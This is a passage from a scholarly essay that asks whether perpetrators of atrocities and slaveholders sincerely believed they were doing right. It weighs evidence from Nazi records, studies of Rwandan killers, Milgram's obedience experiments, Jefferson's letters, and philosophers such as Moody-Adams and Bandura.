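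This reply explains why the Nazis hid the killing from Jews, foreigners and the German public, but it explains less well why they avoided the subject among themselves. Hitler rarely spoke of it even in his own headquarters, and the men of Battalion 101 treated the Józefów massacre as taboo. Arendt thought the official euphemisms stopped people from connecting what they were doing with what they had always known about murder. People who need this kind of help are uneasy about what they are doing, but unease is not the same as believing it is wrong, as Huck's guilt over helping Jim shows.

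Himmler also seems to have wanted the secret kept for good. *Himmler Speech* reproduces a passage from 6 October 1943 in which he asked his listeners never to speak of what he told them. He said it might one day be possible to tell the German people more, but he thought it better to take the secret to the grave. So he did not count on even a victorious, Nazi-educated Germany to approve. This fits Evans's idea of a necessary crime. But a man who thinks a crime necessary may believe that he ought to commit it, all things considered. A general who shells a town full of civilians to end a siege may want nobody to hear about it and still think he had no choice. Himmler could have known that the killing broke ordinary moral rules and sincerely believed that he had to break them.

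Some perpetrators did seem to know that they were doing wrong. After Józefów, Trapp told his driver that if this Jewish business were ever avenged on earth, then "have mercy on us Germans". He had called his orders distasteful and wept over them, but he had carried them out.

Otto Ohlendorf commanded a mobile unit that murdered tens of thousands of Jews in the Soviet Union. After the war, he described the killings in court at Nuremberg and defended them. Goldhagen quotes a letter Ohlendorf smuggled out of prison to his wife, in which he wrote that they had faced demons fighting against them and asked "what else could we have done?" He may have wanted her good opinion, but by then he had no secret to protect, and he seems to have expected her to share this belief.

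## What do studies of perpetrators and of moral conviction show?

Social scientists can choose their own questions, whereas historians of Reserve Police Battalion 101 depended on the ones West German investigators had asked. They have interviewed killers in prison and paid volunteers to imagine hurting strangers, and some of them conclude that much violence comes from a sense of what is right. If they are right, sincere wrongdoing would be common.

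### Is most violence meant to be right?

In *Virtuous Violence* (2014), the anthropologist Alan Fiske and the psychologist Tage Rai argue that most violence is morally motivated. Transcend's *Beastly*, a reposted essay on cruelty, contrasts this with the familiar explanations that people use violence coldly to get what they want or that they lose control of themselves. In the chapter *Violence is morally motivated to regulate social relationships*, Fiske and Rai propose that a violent person is trying to make a relationship what he thinks it ought to be. For instance, a man who kills his sister because he thinks she has dishonoured the family believes he is putting the family right.

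*The prevailing wisdom*, another chapter, says that people usually have many motives pulling in different directions, and that someone may need non-moral motives as well as moral ones to bring himself to carry out a killing he considers a duty. A person with such mixed motives can still be sincere.

The word "most" is harder to defend. In *The dénouement*, Fiske and Rai concede that the available data can't show what proportion of violence is morally motivated, though they were impressed by how much of it seemed to be in the research they reviewed. They also say their theory would be wrong if psychopaths, who largely lack moral emotions, committed most violence. This test is too easy to pass, because people who aren't psychopaths can also be violent for non-moral reasons. A robber might beat a shopkeeper just to get at the till, and enough robberies like that would also refute the theory.

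A reviewer in *Times Higher Education* complained that Fiske and Rai's book lumps together "pretty much everything cultural agents do" as virtuous violence. It even has a chapter on moral motives for rape, in which they stress that they are describing the rapist's motives and not their own values. They use "moral" as a technical term for regulating relationships by an ideal, and they think the theory would be a good one even if this did not exactly match the everyday meaning. A gang member who beats a rival to keep him off the gang's territory has a moral motive in this sense, but he may still think the beating was wrong. The existence claim is about people who would say that what they did was right, so a moral motive in Fiske and Rai's sense is not enough to make a person sincere.

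### Dehumanisation and deserved harm

A common explanation of atrocities is that the killers stopped seeing their victims as human. On this view, moral inhibitions normally keep people from violence, and dehumanisation removes those inhibitions. The view hardly allows for killers who are motivated by their morality. Rai, Valdesolo and Graham (2017) tested it in *Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence*, using five experiments on Americans who were recruited online and paid 25 cents each.

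They defined dehumanisation narrowly, as failing to see someone as having a mind that can plan, feel pain, love and hate. They predicted that it would make people more willing to harm others as a means to something else, such as money, but not more willing to harm people they thought deserved it.

In the first experiment, some participants said how much they approved of buying goods made in sweatshops and of experimenting on animals. Others said how much they approved of executing murderers and killing enemy soldiers. All then rated the victims' minds. The questions in the second experiment were only about military drone strikes, but described the dead either as Iraqi civilians or as Islamic State terrorists.

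In the third experiment, people imagined that they could break a stranger's thumb anonymously. Some were told they would get $2 million for it, and others that the stranger recruited poor young women into prostitution. He was described either only as "a man" or as John, a 29-year-old with brown hair who was ambitious and imaginative but also insecure. In the last two experiments, participants imagined pricking a stranger's finger with a pin, either for $10 or because he was evil and enjoyed making people suffer, and then rated his mind. Control groups rated his mind without imagining any harm.

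| Experiment | Participants | Harm for gain or another end | Harm as deserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Correlation between seeing more mind in the victims and approving of the harm | 187 | −0.39 | −0.01 |
| 2. The same, for drone strikes | 101 | −0.34 | 0.11 |
| 3. Willingness to break the thumb, from 1 to 7 | 363 | 4.64 for "a man", 3.90 for John | 4.04 for "a man", 4.13 for John |
| 4. Rating of the stranger's mind, from 1 to 5 | 352 | 3.91 after imagining harm, 4.46 without | 3.98 after imagining harm, 3.78 without |
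| 5. The same, when the stranger was asleep | 362 | 2.99 after imagining harm, 2.85 without | 3.60 after imagining harm, 2.98 without |

People who saw less of a mind in sweatshop workers and laboratory animals approved more of using them, but people's willingness to kill murderers and soldiers did not depend on how much of a mind they saw in them. Knowing a few details about a man named John made people less willing to hurt him for money, but it did not make them less willing to punish him. When people imagined punishing a sleeping man, they saw more of a mind in him, perhaps because punishment seems pointless if the victim cannot understand it.

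The third experiment provides the weakest evidence. It is the only one that changed how people saw the victim and then measured their willingness to hurt him, but the difference between the money and punishment conditions was only marginally significant (p = 0.086). The fourth gave a much clearer contrast. FORRT, which catalogues replication attempts, lists one for this paper, by Holzmeister and colleagues in 2024, and records it as successful.

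Philosophers had already raised doubts about dehumanisation on other grounds. As Rai and colleagues summarise the objection, someone who doesn't see a victim as human should be indifferent to the victim's suffering, not eager to cause it. Perpetrators who put their victims through show trials, humiliate them, or tell them that they deserve what is happening seem to see them as people. The philosopher Kate Manne gives the example of Elliot Rodger, who carried out a mass shooting in California in 2014. He was angry with women because he knew they could choose, and he said he was punishing them for choosing other men.

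Other psychologists have found that moral anger and dehumanisation go together. Bastian, Denson and Haslam (2013) reported in *The Roles of Dehumanization and Moral Outrage in Retributive Justice* that people who felt more anger, disgust or contempt towards a criminal also dehumanised him more, with correlations between 0.21 and 0.37 across three studies. In *'It's not just immoral!'* (2025), people rated wrongdoers as less "evolved" the more their acts harmed others or degraded the body, but cheating and betrayal had no significant effect.

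Much of this conflict arises because studies measure dehumanisation differently. Rai and colleagues object that earlier studies treated calling someone cold or unsophisticated, or comparing him to an animal, as dehumanisation. People can do these things out of hatred for someone whose mind they fully recognise. The researchers admit, however, that real perpetrators who compare victims to animals may be doing more than failing to notice their minds, and that people may deny some human qualities while granting others. *Dehumanization and mass violence*, a study of Nazi propaganda between 1927 and 1945, notes that little research has tested the link between dehumanisation and violence in actual massacres.

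Rai and colleagues suggest that comparing Jews to rats may have done less to inflame Nazi officials than to make the German public indifferent. In his speeches of October 1943, Himmler expressed both indifference to Russian women digging an anti-tank ditch and fear of what Jewish children might do when they grew up.

The experiments weaken one argument that sincere people cannot commit great wrongs. If people can want to hurt someone they see as fully human because they think he deserves it, a killer does not have to numb his conscience first. But the participants only imagined pricking a stranger's finger, which is far less serious than murder, and they were told as fact that the stranger was guilty. Real persecutors had to come to believe that their victims were guilty, and the experiments cannot show whether they did so honestly.

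### What Rwandan killers gave as reasons

Between April and July 1994, the Rwandan government led a campaign to exterminate the country's Tutsi minority. At least 500,000 people died, and many of the killers were Hutu civilians. The political scientist Scott Straus interviewed 210 of them in 2002. *How many perpetrators were there in the Rwandan genocide?* (Straus 2004) describes his methods. He chose prisoners who had confessed and been sentenced, because they had less reason to lie than men awaiting trial. He drew most of them at random from lists at 15 prisons so that officials could not pick whom he met.

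Straus recalls in *Studying Perpetrators* (2017) that he had expected monsters with a racist view of history. The men he interviewed were ordinary in age, education and family life. They described the fear and uncertainty of the civil war, pressure from other men, and superiors who came to mobilise them face to face. They felt like powerless peasants in a state that reached into every village. Straus found that "it was not really dehumanization", since they said they had seen Tutsis as neighbours, relatives and sometimes mentors. When he pressed them, many answered that the Tutsi was the enemy, that this was the law and that they had to do it.

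A man who gave that answer might well have thought he was doing right, because he believed that his neighbours were enemies in a war and that the law required him to kill them, or he might have repeated the slogan insincerely because it was the safest thing to say. Omar McDoom's research suggests that belief mattered. He argues in *Rwanda's Ordinary Killers* (McDoom 2005) that the state could mobilise so many people only because Hutus had absorbed the idea that Tutsis had oppressed them in the past and were fighting the civil war to do so again. A man who accepted this could see the killing as defence.

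In *Listening to the Perpetrators of Genocide* (Caspar 2024), the neuroscientist Emilie Caspar counts the reasons perpetrators gave for taking part. In 2021 she and her assistants interviewed 55 men who had served their sentences. She left out five who said they were innocent and one who was always drunk. Of the remaining 49, 33 said the "bad government" had told them to kill. Ten said somebody had forced them, nine blamed the group they attacked with, and four wanted to loot. Only two said they had killed Tutsis because of their race, and one of them added that the authorities had accused Tutsis of killing the country's leader.

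Few of these men claimed to have done right. But "bad government" combines a reason for acting with a condemnation made after the genocide. Hardly anyone in 1994 can have obeyed the government because it was bad, so the phrase doesn't show what a man thought of the government when he picked up his machete. Caspar also points out that obedience makes a perfect excuse, and that Rwandans had disobeyed when it suited them. When the price of coffee collapsed in the 1980s, some farmers illegally uprooted their coffee trees. One man who said he was innocent told her team that he had refused to join the killers and paid a fine of 21,000 francs.

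Prison interviews are also a poor way to find committed believers. Straus expected his sample to leave out the worst killers, because many had died or fled to Congo, and the leaders were awaiting trial in Tanzania. Those who came home were less likely to plead guilty. He considered motive one of the subjects on which prisoners were most likely to give misleading answers. His university's ethics board did not let him interview people who had not taken part, so he could not say why one man killed and another did not.

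*Why Some Killed and Others Did Not* made that comparison using a later survey of 294 Rwandans. It reports that one in five Hutu men committed an act of violence, and that they differed little from those who did not. This makes it harder to believe that only an unusual kind of person took part, but people who look alike on a survey can have quite different beliefs.

The killers' behavior gives a different impression from their interviews. *Festive Days of Killing* examines the noise that the persecutors made in those months and argues that it expressed the new social order they wanted. Men who celebrate are probably not acting only from fear, but a crowd can enjoy itself without anyone in it having considered whether the killing is right.

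Caspar's work in Cambodia shows how much research on perpetrators depends on their willingness to talk about what they did. She and local staff interviewed 60 former members of the Khmer Rouge, the movement whose rule from 1975 to 1979 killed more than a million people. All of them, including men who had been soldiers or had taken prisoners to the killing fields, said they had hurt nobody.

### Were Milgram's volunteers committed to the cause?

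The American psychologist Stanley Milgram seemed to show that obedience alone could explain such killing. In the early 1960s he recruited volunteers, mostly men, for what they thought was a study of memory. Each volunteer was told to give another man an electric shock whenever the man forgot a word, starting at 15 volts and adding 15 each time. The other man worked for Milgram, and the shocks were fake. In the best-known version, every volunteer went to at least 300 volts, and 65 per cent went to the maximum of 450. Milgram thought that people hand responsibility over to whoever is in charge. If so, an obedient killer has stopped asking whether his act is right, and he is neither sincere nor hypocritical.

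Haslam and Reicher (2012), in *Contesting the "Nature" Of Conformity*, offer another explanation, which they call engaged followership: people obey when they identify with an authority and believe in its cause. They point out that Milgram ran about 30 versions of the experiment, that the share of volunteers who reached 450 volts ranged from none to nearly all, and that most people across all the versions refused to go that far. Fewer obeyed when Milgram moved the experiment from Yale University to commercial premises. Volunteers tended to continue when the experimenter said that the experiment required it but usually refused when he told them they had no choice, which is hard to explain if people simply follow orders.

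Haslam and Reicher had also run a mock prison with the BBC, in which they randomly assigned men to be guards or prisoners. Unlike the organiser of the more famous Stanford experiment, they did not tell the guards how to behave. The men acted as a group only to the extent that they identified with it, and did not automatically take on their roles. The prisoners used their solidarity to overturn the guards' authority.

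What some of Milgram's volunteers wrote afterwards suggests that they believed in the cause. The American Scholar's *New Insight on a Famous Study* describes the box of transcribed responses that a colleague of Haslam and Reicher found in Milgram's archive at Yale. One man wrote that he was "happy to have been of service" and urged Milgram to continue as long as good could come of it. But he wrote this after Milgram had explained the real experiment and praised the volunteers for advancing science.

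Matthew Hollander and Jason Turowetz therefore turned to interviews recorded straight after the sessions. Jarrett (2017), in *New analysis suggests most Milgram participants realised the "obedience experiments" were not really dangerous*, reports their findings from 91 of these interviews, 46 with people who had gone to 450 volts and 45 with people who had refused at some point. Of the obedient volunteers, 72 per cent said at least once that the other man had not really come to harm, just under 60 per cent said they had been following instructions, and fewer than a quarter mentioned the importance of the experiment. Only six of the 91 people used the word "science" or "scientific".

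These interviews are strong evidence against the idea that most of the volunteers were serving science. But the interviewer had just played the experimenter, and a volunteer who feared that he had electrocuted somebody had good reason to say he had never believed in the danger. If he was telling the truth, he was right that there was no danger, and his case reveals little about people who know that they are killing. In *Multiple compliant processes* (2018), Hollander and Turowetz continued their debate with Haslam and Reicher.

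Newer experiments give engaged followership some support. In *Engaged followership and toxic science*, Birney, Reicher and colleagues (2022) had people do an online version of Milgram's task that supposedly served either neuroscience or social science. They expected people to go further for neuroscience because it seems more like real science. That happened in the first two of their four studies but not in the third. In *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority*, participants gave real shocks, set to a level of pain they had accepted for themselves. Of the 70 reasons the researchers counted from participants who never chose to disobey, 31 were about helping science.

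Research reported in 2026 raises a new difficulty. David Kaposi and David Sumeghy listened to tapes of Milgram's sessions to see whether obedient volunteers had followed the rest of the procedure, such as announcing the voltage before each shock. Robbins's *Milgram's subjects were never aligned* reports that, in 136 sessions from four versions of the experiment, the people who kept giving shocks had stopped following the full protocol. PsyPost's *Audio tapes reveal mass rule breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments* (2026) explains that the scientific purpose was supposed to justify the shocks, and a memory test run carelessly has no scientific purpose. A volunteer who believed in the research should have taken care over it, unless he was too upset to concentrate.

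Some explanations of obedience don't require belief in the cause. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (2025) lists several, including that openly defying someone in authority is considered rude and that people tend to continue a task once they have started it. These would apply to the policeman at Józefów who did not want to look like a coward. Haslam and Reicher's claim that Eichmann was a believer is better supported, but the best evidence for it is still the Argentina recordings, and laboratory studies add little to them.

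### Wrongdoers' opinions of themselves

Milgram's volunteers were explaining themselves after doing something that looked bad, and people in that position tend to judge themselves kindly. In *Behind bars but above the bar*, Sedikides, Meek and colleagues (2014) asked prisoners to compare themselves with people outside prison on good qualities such as kindness and morality. The prisoners rated themselves above average on every quality except obeying the law, where they rated themselves average.

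Taylor, Eisenbarth and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining the Better-Than-Average Effect Among Prisoners*, questioned 85 men in two British prisons, most of them sexual offenders, and 67 men from the surrounding community. The prisoners thought their own crimes were less planned and less in character than other prisoners' crimes, but not significantly more justified. They seem to have kept a good opinion of themselves by treating the crime as out of character rather than by believing it was right.

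The same distinction applies to people accused of genocide. *Perpetrators of genocide say they're 'good people'* (Grabmeier 2017) reports a study of more than 10,000 pages of testimony by 27 defendants at the international tribunal for Rwanda. The defendants appealed to their good character more often than they used all other explanations combined, but they did so to argue that they were not guilty. A man who says he is too decent to have taken part in a massacre accepts, at least in public, that decent people do not take part in massacres. Himmler, by contrast, told his officers at Posen that they had stayed decent while killing. Even so, a person's claim to be good is poor evidence that he thinks his crimes were right.

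Researchers can show what people will do in a laboratory when given a reason, and they can record the reasons that killers are willing to give years later. They have almost no access to what people believe while they are killing. Straus notes that nobody has interviewed killers in the act or could run an experiment on them, and after more than a decade of this work he still felt that something in the men's stories did not add up. Some had told him that they lost their minds, that the devil seized them, or that they stopped thinking. If that is true, it may make no sense to ask whether such a man believed at that moment that he was doing right. But many of them killed on more than one day, so they had time in between to think about what they were doing.

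## Were the wrongdoers insincere, or did they deceive themselves?

Slaveholders in the American South had their whole lives to think about what they were doing, whereas Rwandan killers often had only a night between attacks. Many slaveholders also left letters, speeches and laws, which historians can use to test a suspicion that has come up in every case so far, that people who did great wrongs either knew their actions were wrong or deliberately avoided finding out.

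One reason to suspect the wrongdoers were insincere is that they usually profited. The conquerors of Peru got Indian labour, Catholic bishops got the Donatists' churches, and slaveholders got crops picked by people they didn't pay. The justification also often came after the profit. If a belief leads people to do wrong, they should hold it before they act, and some should act on it even when they lose by it. A belief that appears only when there is an income to defend, and mainly among those who receive it, looks like an excuse. A sceptic can also say that wrongdoers use moral language because it quiets critics, attracts helpers and lets them live with themselves. But a justification can comfort only people who at least half believe it, so those who use it for comfort are not simply lying.

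### Knowing, not caring and not wanting to know

A hypocrite professes a value he knows he is violating. An indifferent person doesn't care whether he is violating it. A self-deceived person believes what he says only because he wants to, despite the evidence he has. Someone in affected ignorance avoids finding out whether he is violating it, as Albert Speer did when he passed the crowds at the Berlin railway station.

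People can also do wrong knowingly and admit it. In January 1773 the Virginia politician Patrick Henry thanked a Quaker, Robert Pleasants, for sending him a book against the slave trade. In the letter, *Patrick Henry to Robert Pleasants*, he called slavery inconsistent with the Bible and destructive of liberty. He then confessed that he owned slaves he had bought himself, writing "I am drawn along by ye. general inconvenience of living without them". He said he could not justify it. Henry was not a hypocrite, at least towards Pleasants, but he was not a sincere wrongdoer either.

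If every perpetrator had been a hypocrite, indifferent, or like Henry, the existence claim would be false, because none of them would have believed that he was doing right. Self-deception is less damaging to the claim, because a self-deceived slaveholder believes that slavery is right and may act on that belief. He still shows that a clear conscience does not protect someone from doing wrong, but he is not a clear example of sincerity, because he was not honest with himself. The effect of affected ignorance depends on what the person believes. A man who refuses to ask whether slavery is wrong may have no opinion about it, in which case he is not sincere. Or he may have an opinion and avoid anything that might disturb it, which makes him much like the self-deceiver.

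### From necessary evil to positive good

Southern slaveholders of Henry's generation often called slavery a necessary evil that would end some day. On 6 February 1837 Senator John C. Calhoun of South Carolina told the Senate that it was "a positive good". In the speech, printed in Teaching American History's *Slavery a Positive Good*, he claimed that Africans had never been so civilised as they were under American slavery. He said that in every wealthy society one part of the community had lived on the labour of another, and that an old slave among family and friends was better off than a pauper in a European poorhouse. He also said openly that "the honor and interests" of the people he represented were at stake.

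Between Henry's letter and Calhoun's speech, slavery had become a much bigger business. The United States had about 700,000 slaves in 1790 and more than two million in 1830, according to the introduction to Calhoun's *Speech on Abolition Petitions*. In an 1899 history reproduced by Documenting the American South, John Spencer Bassett described how this growth changed opinion in North Carolina. In 1800 the state was mostly small farms, and slavery's many opponents there were strong enough to restrain legislators who wanted slaves treated more harshly. Bassett blamed the "aristocracy of cotton" for ending any chance that slavery would gradually soften into freedom.

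Slavery's critics had grown bolder too. David Walker, a free black man in Boston, published a pamphlet against slavery in 1829. In 1831 William Lloyd Garrison founded an abolitionist newspaper and Nat Turner led a slave revolt in Virginia. *The defense of slavery shifted in the South, Civil War followed* (2022) summarises work by Jeffrey Grynaviski and Michael Munger, who call the new doctrine a "conscious project of ideological reconstruction". If they are right, its creators knew they were arguing for a conclusion they had already reached.

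According to *Proslavery Writing*, historians no longer accept that the South simply switched from one defence to the other in 1831. *The Proslavery Argument in the Early Republic, 1790-1830*, a thesis from the University of Virginia, finds that southerners had assembled most of the arguments by 1830. In *Proslavery*, Tise (2004) traces them to conservative New England and thinks that even in the 1830s most slaveowners would have agreed that slavery was an evil. If the arguments came from New England, slaveholders did not invent them to protect their own income, though they may have adopted them for that reason.

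Even honest people start defending a practice they had taken for granted when somebody attacks it, so the link between the doctrine and slavery's critics is weak evidence of insincerity. The link with profit is more suspicious. But even if the first men to call slavery a positive good did so cynically, a planter's son born in 1825 would have heard it from people he trusted. According to The New York Review of Books, lawyers, politicians, clergymen and physical anthropologists all defended slavery before the Civil War. The later slaveholders may therefore have been more sincere than the founders, who owned slaves while deploring slavery.

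Historians disagree about how many slaveholders were at ease with slavery. Ford (2024) discusses Charles Sellers's argument that evangelical Christianity and democratic ideals kept many white southerners from ever fully accepting the proslavery case, and that they held on to slavery out of economic need and racial fear. Fox-Genovese (2005), in *The Mind of the Master Class*, instead presents a great many slaveholders as intelligent, honourable and pious people who presided over a great evil.

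### Jefferson's interests and duties

Thomas Jefferson condemned slavery in print and owned slaves until he died. In Query XVIII of his *Notes on the State of Virginia*, he wrote that slavery turned masters into despots and taught their children to imitate them. He expected no help from God if the slaves rose, and wrote, "I tremble for my country when I reflect that God is just". *Thomas Jefferson and the Problem of Slavery* (Cohen, 1969) records that Jefferson was still calling slavery unlawful in the last year of his life.

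In July 1814 Edward Coles, a young Virginian, asked Jefferson to lead a campaign for gradual emancipation. Coles wrote that he had decided never to hold slaves, and that this was forcing him to leave Virginia and all his family and friends. Jefferson replied on 25 August. He praised Coles's feelings but declined, writing that the work was for the young and that an old man could only offer his prayers. He also advised Coles not to free his own slaves. He claimed that people brought up in slavery were as incapable as children of looking after themselves, so a good master should feed, clothe and protect them until the state could do more. He added that Virginia's laws did not permit Coles to turn them loose, and that selling them would put them in the power of worse masters.

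Coles replied that Benjamin Franklin had worked against slavery in Pennsylvania at an older age than Jefferson was then. *Jefferson rejected even voluntary emancipation* (John Q, 2022) recounts that Coles took the seventeen people he had inherited to Illinois and freed them there, so a determined owner could get round Virginia's laws.

Jefferson was plainly not a sincere believer in slavery. He may have sincerely believed that freeing his own slaves would harm them, but this belief suited him well. In January 1819, after five small children had died in a year, he wrote to Joel Yancey, fearing that the overseers were not giving mothers enough time to care for their children. He told Yancey that a child raised every two years was worth more than the crop of the best labouring man, and that here, as always, "providence has made our interests & our duties coincide perfectly". The next year, in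 a letter to John Wayles Eppes, he described what a woman who had a child every two years produced as "an addition to the capital".

The writer Henry Wiencek, whose argument History News Network discusses, thinks profit explains Jefferson's silence about emancipation. He points to a 1792 letter in which, on his reading, Jefferson calculated that slave births brought him 4 per cent a year. The letter to Yancey is consistent with greed, although Jefferson was also asking that mothers be given more time with their children. The letter looks most like self-deception, because a man who finds that his duty and his interest always coincide has probably stopped looking for cases where they conflict.

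Private letters are not always candid, either. In an April 1820 letter to John Holmes, Jefferson wrote that slaveholders had "the wolf by the ear", with justice in one scale and self-preservation in the other. *Jefferson cries wolf in night* (2009) reports the historian Robert Pierce Forbes's observation that Jefferson used this gloomy tone with northerners and with southerners who opposed compromise over slavery in Missouri, but not with political allies who supported it.

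Jefferson's letter to Coles also contains some of the best evidence that other slaveholders were sincere. He wrote that few of the men already in their prime when he entered politics had yet doubted that slaves were as legitimate a kind of property as horses or cattle. They had grown up seeing slaves in a degraded state, he said, and had not reflected that they and their fathers had caused it. Jefferson had no reason to flatter these men. But he also recalled that when Colonel Bland, a respected older member of the legislature, proposed to extend some legal protection to slaves, his colleagues denounced him as an enemy of his country. Their reaction suggests that they had given the question some thought, though they may have been angry because they thought the answer was obvious.

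### Why forbid slaves to read?

In 1830 North Carolina tightened a ban on teaching slaves to read and write, in an act included in ANCHOR, a collection of the state's historical documents. A white teacher faced a fine of $100 to $200 or prison, a free black teacher twenty to thirty-nine lashes, and a slave who taught another slave thirty-nine lashes. The stated reason was that teaching slaves to read tended "to excite dissatisfaction in their minds" and cause rebellion. According to the Equal Justice Initiative, a companion law set the death penalty for a second offence of importing seditious publications. The next year Virginia classed any meeting to teach free black people to read as an unlawful assembly, according to the Zinn Education Project.

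These laws fit badly with what slaveholders said about slaves. If slaves had been incapable of learning, there would have been no need to ban teaching them. North Carolina's act even made an exception for "the use of figures", presumably because a slave who could count was useful. If slaves had been as content as Calhoun claimed, reading a newspaper should not have made them revolt. The Southern judge John Belton O'Neall made a religious argument against the bans. In *The Negro Law of South Carolina* (1848), he asked how Christians could justify keeping a slave from reading the Bible, and urged the state to repeal its own ban. He also remarked that it was usually the owners' children who taught slaves to read, which means that many slaveholding families had seen slaves learn.

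Still, even a government that believes in its own legitimacy may suppress writings it thinks will get people killed. The laws show that legislators did not believe everything they said about slaves' abilities and contentment, but not that they thought slavery was wrong. The bans also hid evidence from later slaveholders, who would meet fewer slaves who could read and might honestly conclude that few were capable of learning.

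### Moody-Adams on affected ignorance

In a 1994 paper, "Culture, Responsibility, and Affected Ignorance", the philosopher Michele Moody-Adams argued against the common excuse that slaveholders of the distant past could not have known better. She argued that even if nobody in a society questioned a practice, it does not follow that nobody could. The free citizens of ancient Greece benefited from slavery, so they had a motive not to examine it. Anyone who can speak a language can negate a sentence, and so can conceive of a world without slaves. Nor, in her view, can a culture make people's choices for them, because it survives only through what individuals choose to do.

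Moody-Adams thought this kind of ignorance was common and often undramatic. A banker may insist on not knowing how his bank makes its profits, and a mother may not ask how her son can afford to give her expensive presents. People often show it just by never considering whether something they do every day might be wrong.

Benson (2001), in *Culture and Responsibility*, replies that the ignorance was not always a refusal to look. Aristotle had as much reason as any other privileged Greek to avoid the subject, but he examined it and concluded that some people were slaves by nature. Slavery also made the evidence against it hard to see, because an aristocrat who never worked beside slaves had little chance to learn how well they could reason. Moody-Adams describes affected ignorance as ignorance of something a person could easily know but chooses not to, and Benson doubts that an ordinary Greek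 could easily have discovered that slavery was wrong.

Benson also thinks that people can put an idea into words without being able to take it seriously. Aristotle playfully described a world in which tools did their own work and nobody needed slaves, but this brought him no closer to imagining how a real society could manage without slavery. Benson's other example is a man born into slavery who came to accept it as a fact of life. He had little to gain from this belief, so it is implausible that he chose ignorance to protect his advantages.

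Aristotle is a weaker example than Benson needs. According to Public Seminar's *What Did Aristotle Think About Slavery*, he knew that other teachers in Athens held that slavery was merely a custom. He considered their objection and reached the answer that suited his class, as one would also expect if he was deceiving himself. Benson, however, claims only that honest inability is at least as probable as wilful error in Aristotle's case. Moody-Adams has shown that a lack of objections is a poor reason to infer that nobody knew better, but not that everyone who failed to object was avoiding the question. Freedman argues in *Knowing Better* that much of the ignorance that benefits the ignorant is not wilful, and whether such people are still to blame is a separate question.

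### Bandura on switching off a standard

The psychologist Albert Bandura tried to explain how people with ordinary moral standards can violate them without feeling guilty. In *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities* (1999), he argues that people normally avoid cruelty because they would condemn themselves for it. This self-condemnation has to be activated, and he uses the term "moral disengagement" for the several ways of preventing that.

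People can redescribe a wrongful act by giving it a noble purpose, using a euphemism or comparing it with something worse. They can hide their own part in it by pointing to their orders or to the many others involved. They can also ignore the consequences, or dehumanise the victims and blame them for what happens. Bandura cites an experiment in which people behaved much more cruelly when the experimenters gave aggression a sanitised name. In his speech, Calhoun gave slavery a noble purpose, civilising Africans, and compared it with the European poorhouse, which he presented as worse. Jefferson's "addition to the capital" is a euphemism for children he owned.

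Bandura's theory tends to imply that apparent hypocrites are self-deceivers. It assumes that wrongdoers hold standards that would condemn them, which may appear to support the sceptic. But Bandura also writes that people do not usually do harm until they have justified it to themselves, and that a noble purpose can make them proud of it. A slaveholder who had gone through this process would believe, when he acted, that he was doing right. The theory also does not distinguish a justification that is an excuse from one that is correct. A soldier who comes to believe that he is fighting a ruthless oppressor has overcome his resistance to killing in the way Bandura describes, even when he is right about the oppressor.

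### The people who objected

Critics of slavery could argue from values their society already held. An antislavery essay published in a Virginia newspaper in 1767, and reprinted by Encyclopedia Virginia, argued that a free man cannot sell himself, because a sale requires a price, and everything a slave has, including the price, would at once belong to his master. If a man cannot sell himself, he can hardly sell his child. Henry appealed to Christianity and the rights of humanity, and O'Neall to the Bible. Las Casas had likewise argued against Sepúlveda from Scripture and Aristotle, and Friedrich Spee criticised the witch trials as a Jesuit. If critics could reach the right answer from premises everyone accepted, others in their society could have reached it too, and those who missed it must have been careless or unwilling to see it.

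Some of these critics lost a great deal by what they did. Robert Pleasants, Henry's correspondent, freed eighty slaves, according to Haverford College. John Adams wrote in his *Letter to Evans* that he had never owned a slave, and that hiring free workers instead had cost him thousands of dollars.

But critics were often few and unusually placed. Pleasants belonged to a religious community that had turned against slavery, so he had friends who would approve of what he did. Adams lived in Massachusetts. Quobna Ottobah Cugoano, who published a book against slavery in 1787, had been a slave himself. *Racial Justice in Cugoano and Africana Philosophy* (2023), on the Blog of the APA, relates his account of being kidnapped on the Gold Coast and sent to Grenada. He knew from experience that slavery was terrible and did not need to work it out from general principles. Most slaveholders never had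 to treat such a man as an equal and consider his argument, although they heard their own slaves' complaints and could have listened.

Coles is the hardest critic of slavery to explain away. He came from a Virginia slaveholding family and stood to gain from slavery, but still rejected it. Yet Jefferson called his voice "solitary", and one exceptional man does not show that his neighbours could easily have reasoned as he did. The shared premises could also support either side, since defenders of slavery quoted the Bible too. Even Adams, who abhorred slavery, said that "the best men in my vicinity" had thought it consistent with their character.

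People can sincerely hold a belief that self-interest helped to produce. A father may believe that his son is innocent of theft mainly because he cannot bear to think him guilty. He will still spend his savings on the boy's defence. Similarly, a slaveholder whose income made him receptive to Calhoun's arguments may have been wholly convinced by them.

### How to test for sincerity

We cannot directly observe what dead people believed, but some evidence of sincerity is harder to fake than a speech. It includes what they gave up for their professed belief, what they wrote in private, what they did when the belief conflicted with their interests, and how they treated criticism. This evidence varies a good deal between cases.

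| Case | Costs borne | Private papers | When belief and interest parted | Response to criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American slaveholders | Few; most profited | Henry and Jefferson admitted the wrong | Henry and Jefferson kept their slaves; Coles freed his | Bans on pamphlets and on teaching slaves to read |
| First crusaders | Often years of income | Charters are pious, but partly formulaic | Many sold property to go; some looted Jerusalem | Little evidence |
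| Conquerors of Peru | Danger and expense, in hope of riches | Wills plead good faith | Encomenderos revolted when the king limited their grants | Some restitution, under pressure from priests |
| Augustine | Few; his church gained property | Letters explain why he changed his mind | He asked for a milder law than the emperor imposed | He answered opponents but also supported coercion |
| Sewall and the Salem jurors | Public shame | Sewall's diary shows remorse | They confessed when silence was easier | They ignored warnings in 1692 and apologised in 1697 |
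| Nazi perpetrators | Varied; refusing to shoot usually cost little | Ohlendorf defended the killing to his wife | Eichmann carried on after Himmler tried to stop | Secrecy and euphemism |

The slaveholders look insincere, partly because Henry and Jefferson wrote so frankly about slavery. Men who had no doubts had less reason to discuss it in letters, so the surviving admissions may lead us to overestimate how many slaveholders knew they were doing wrong. Sewall and the jurors made a real sacrifice, but only after they had changed their minds, so it is better evidence that their confession was honest than that their earlier belief was strong.

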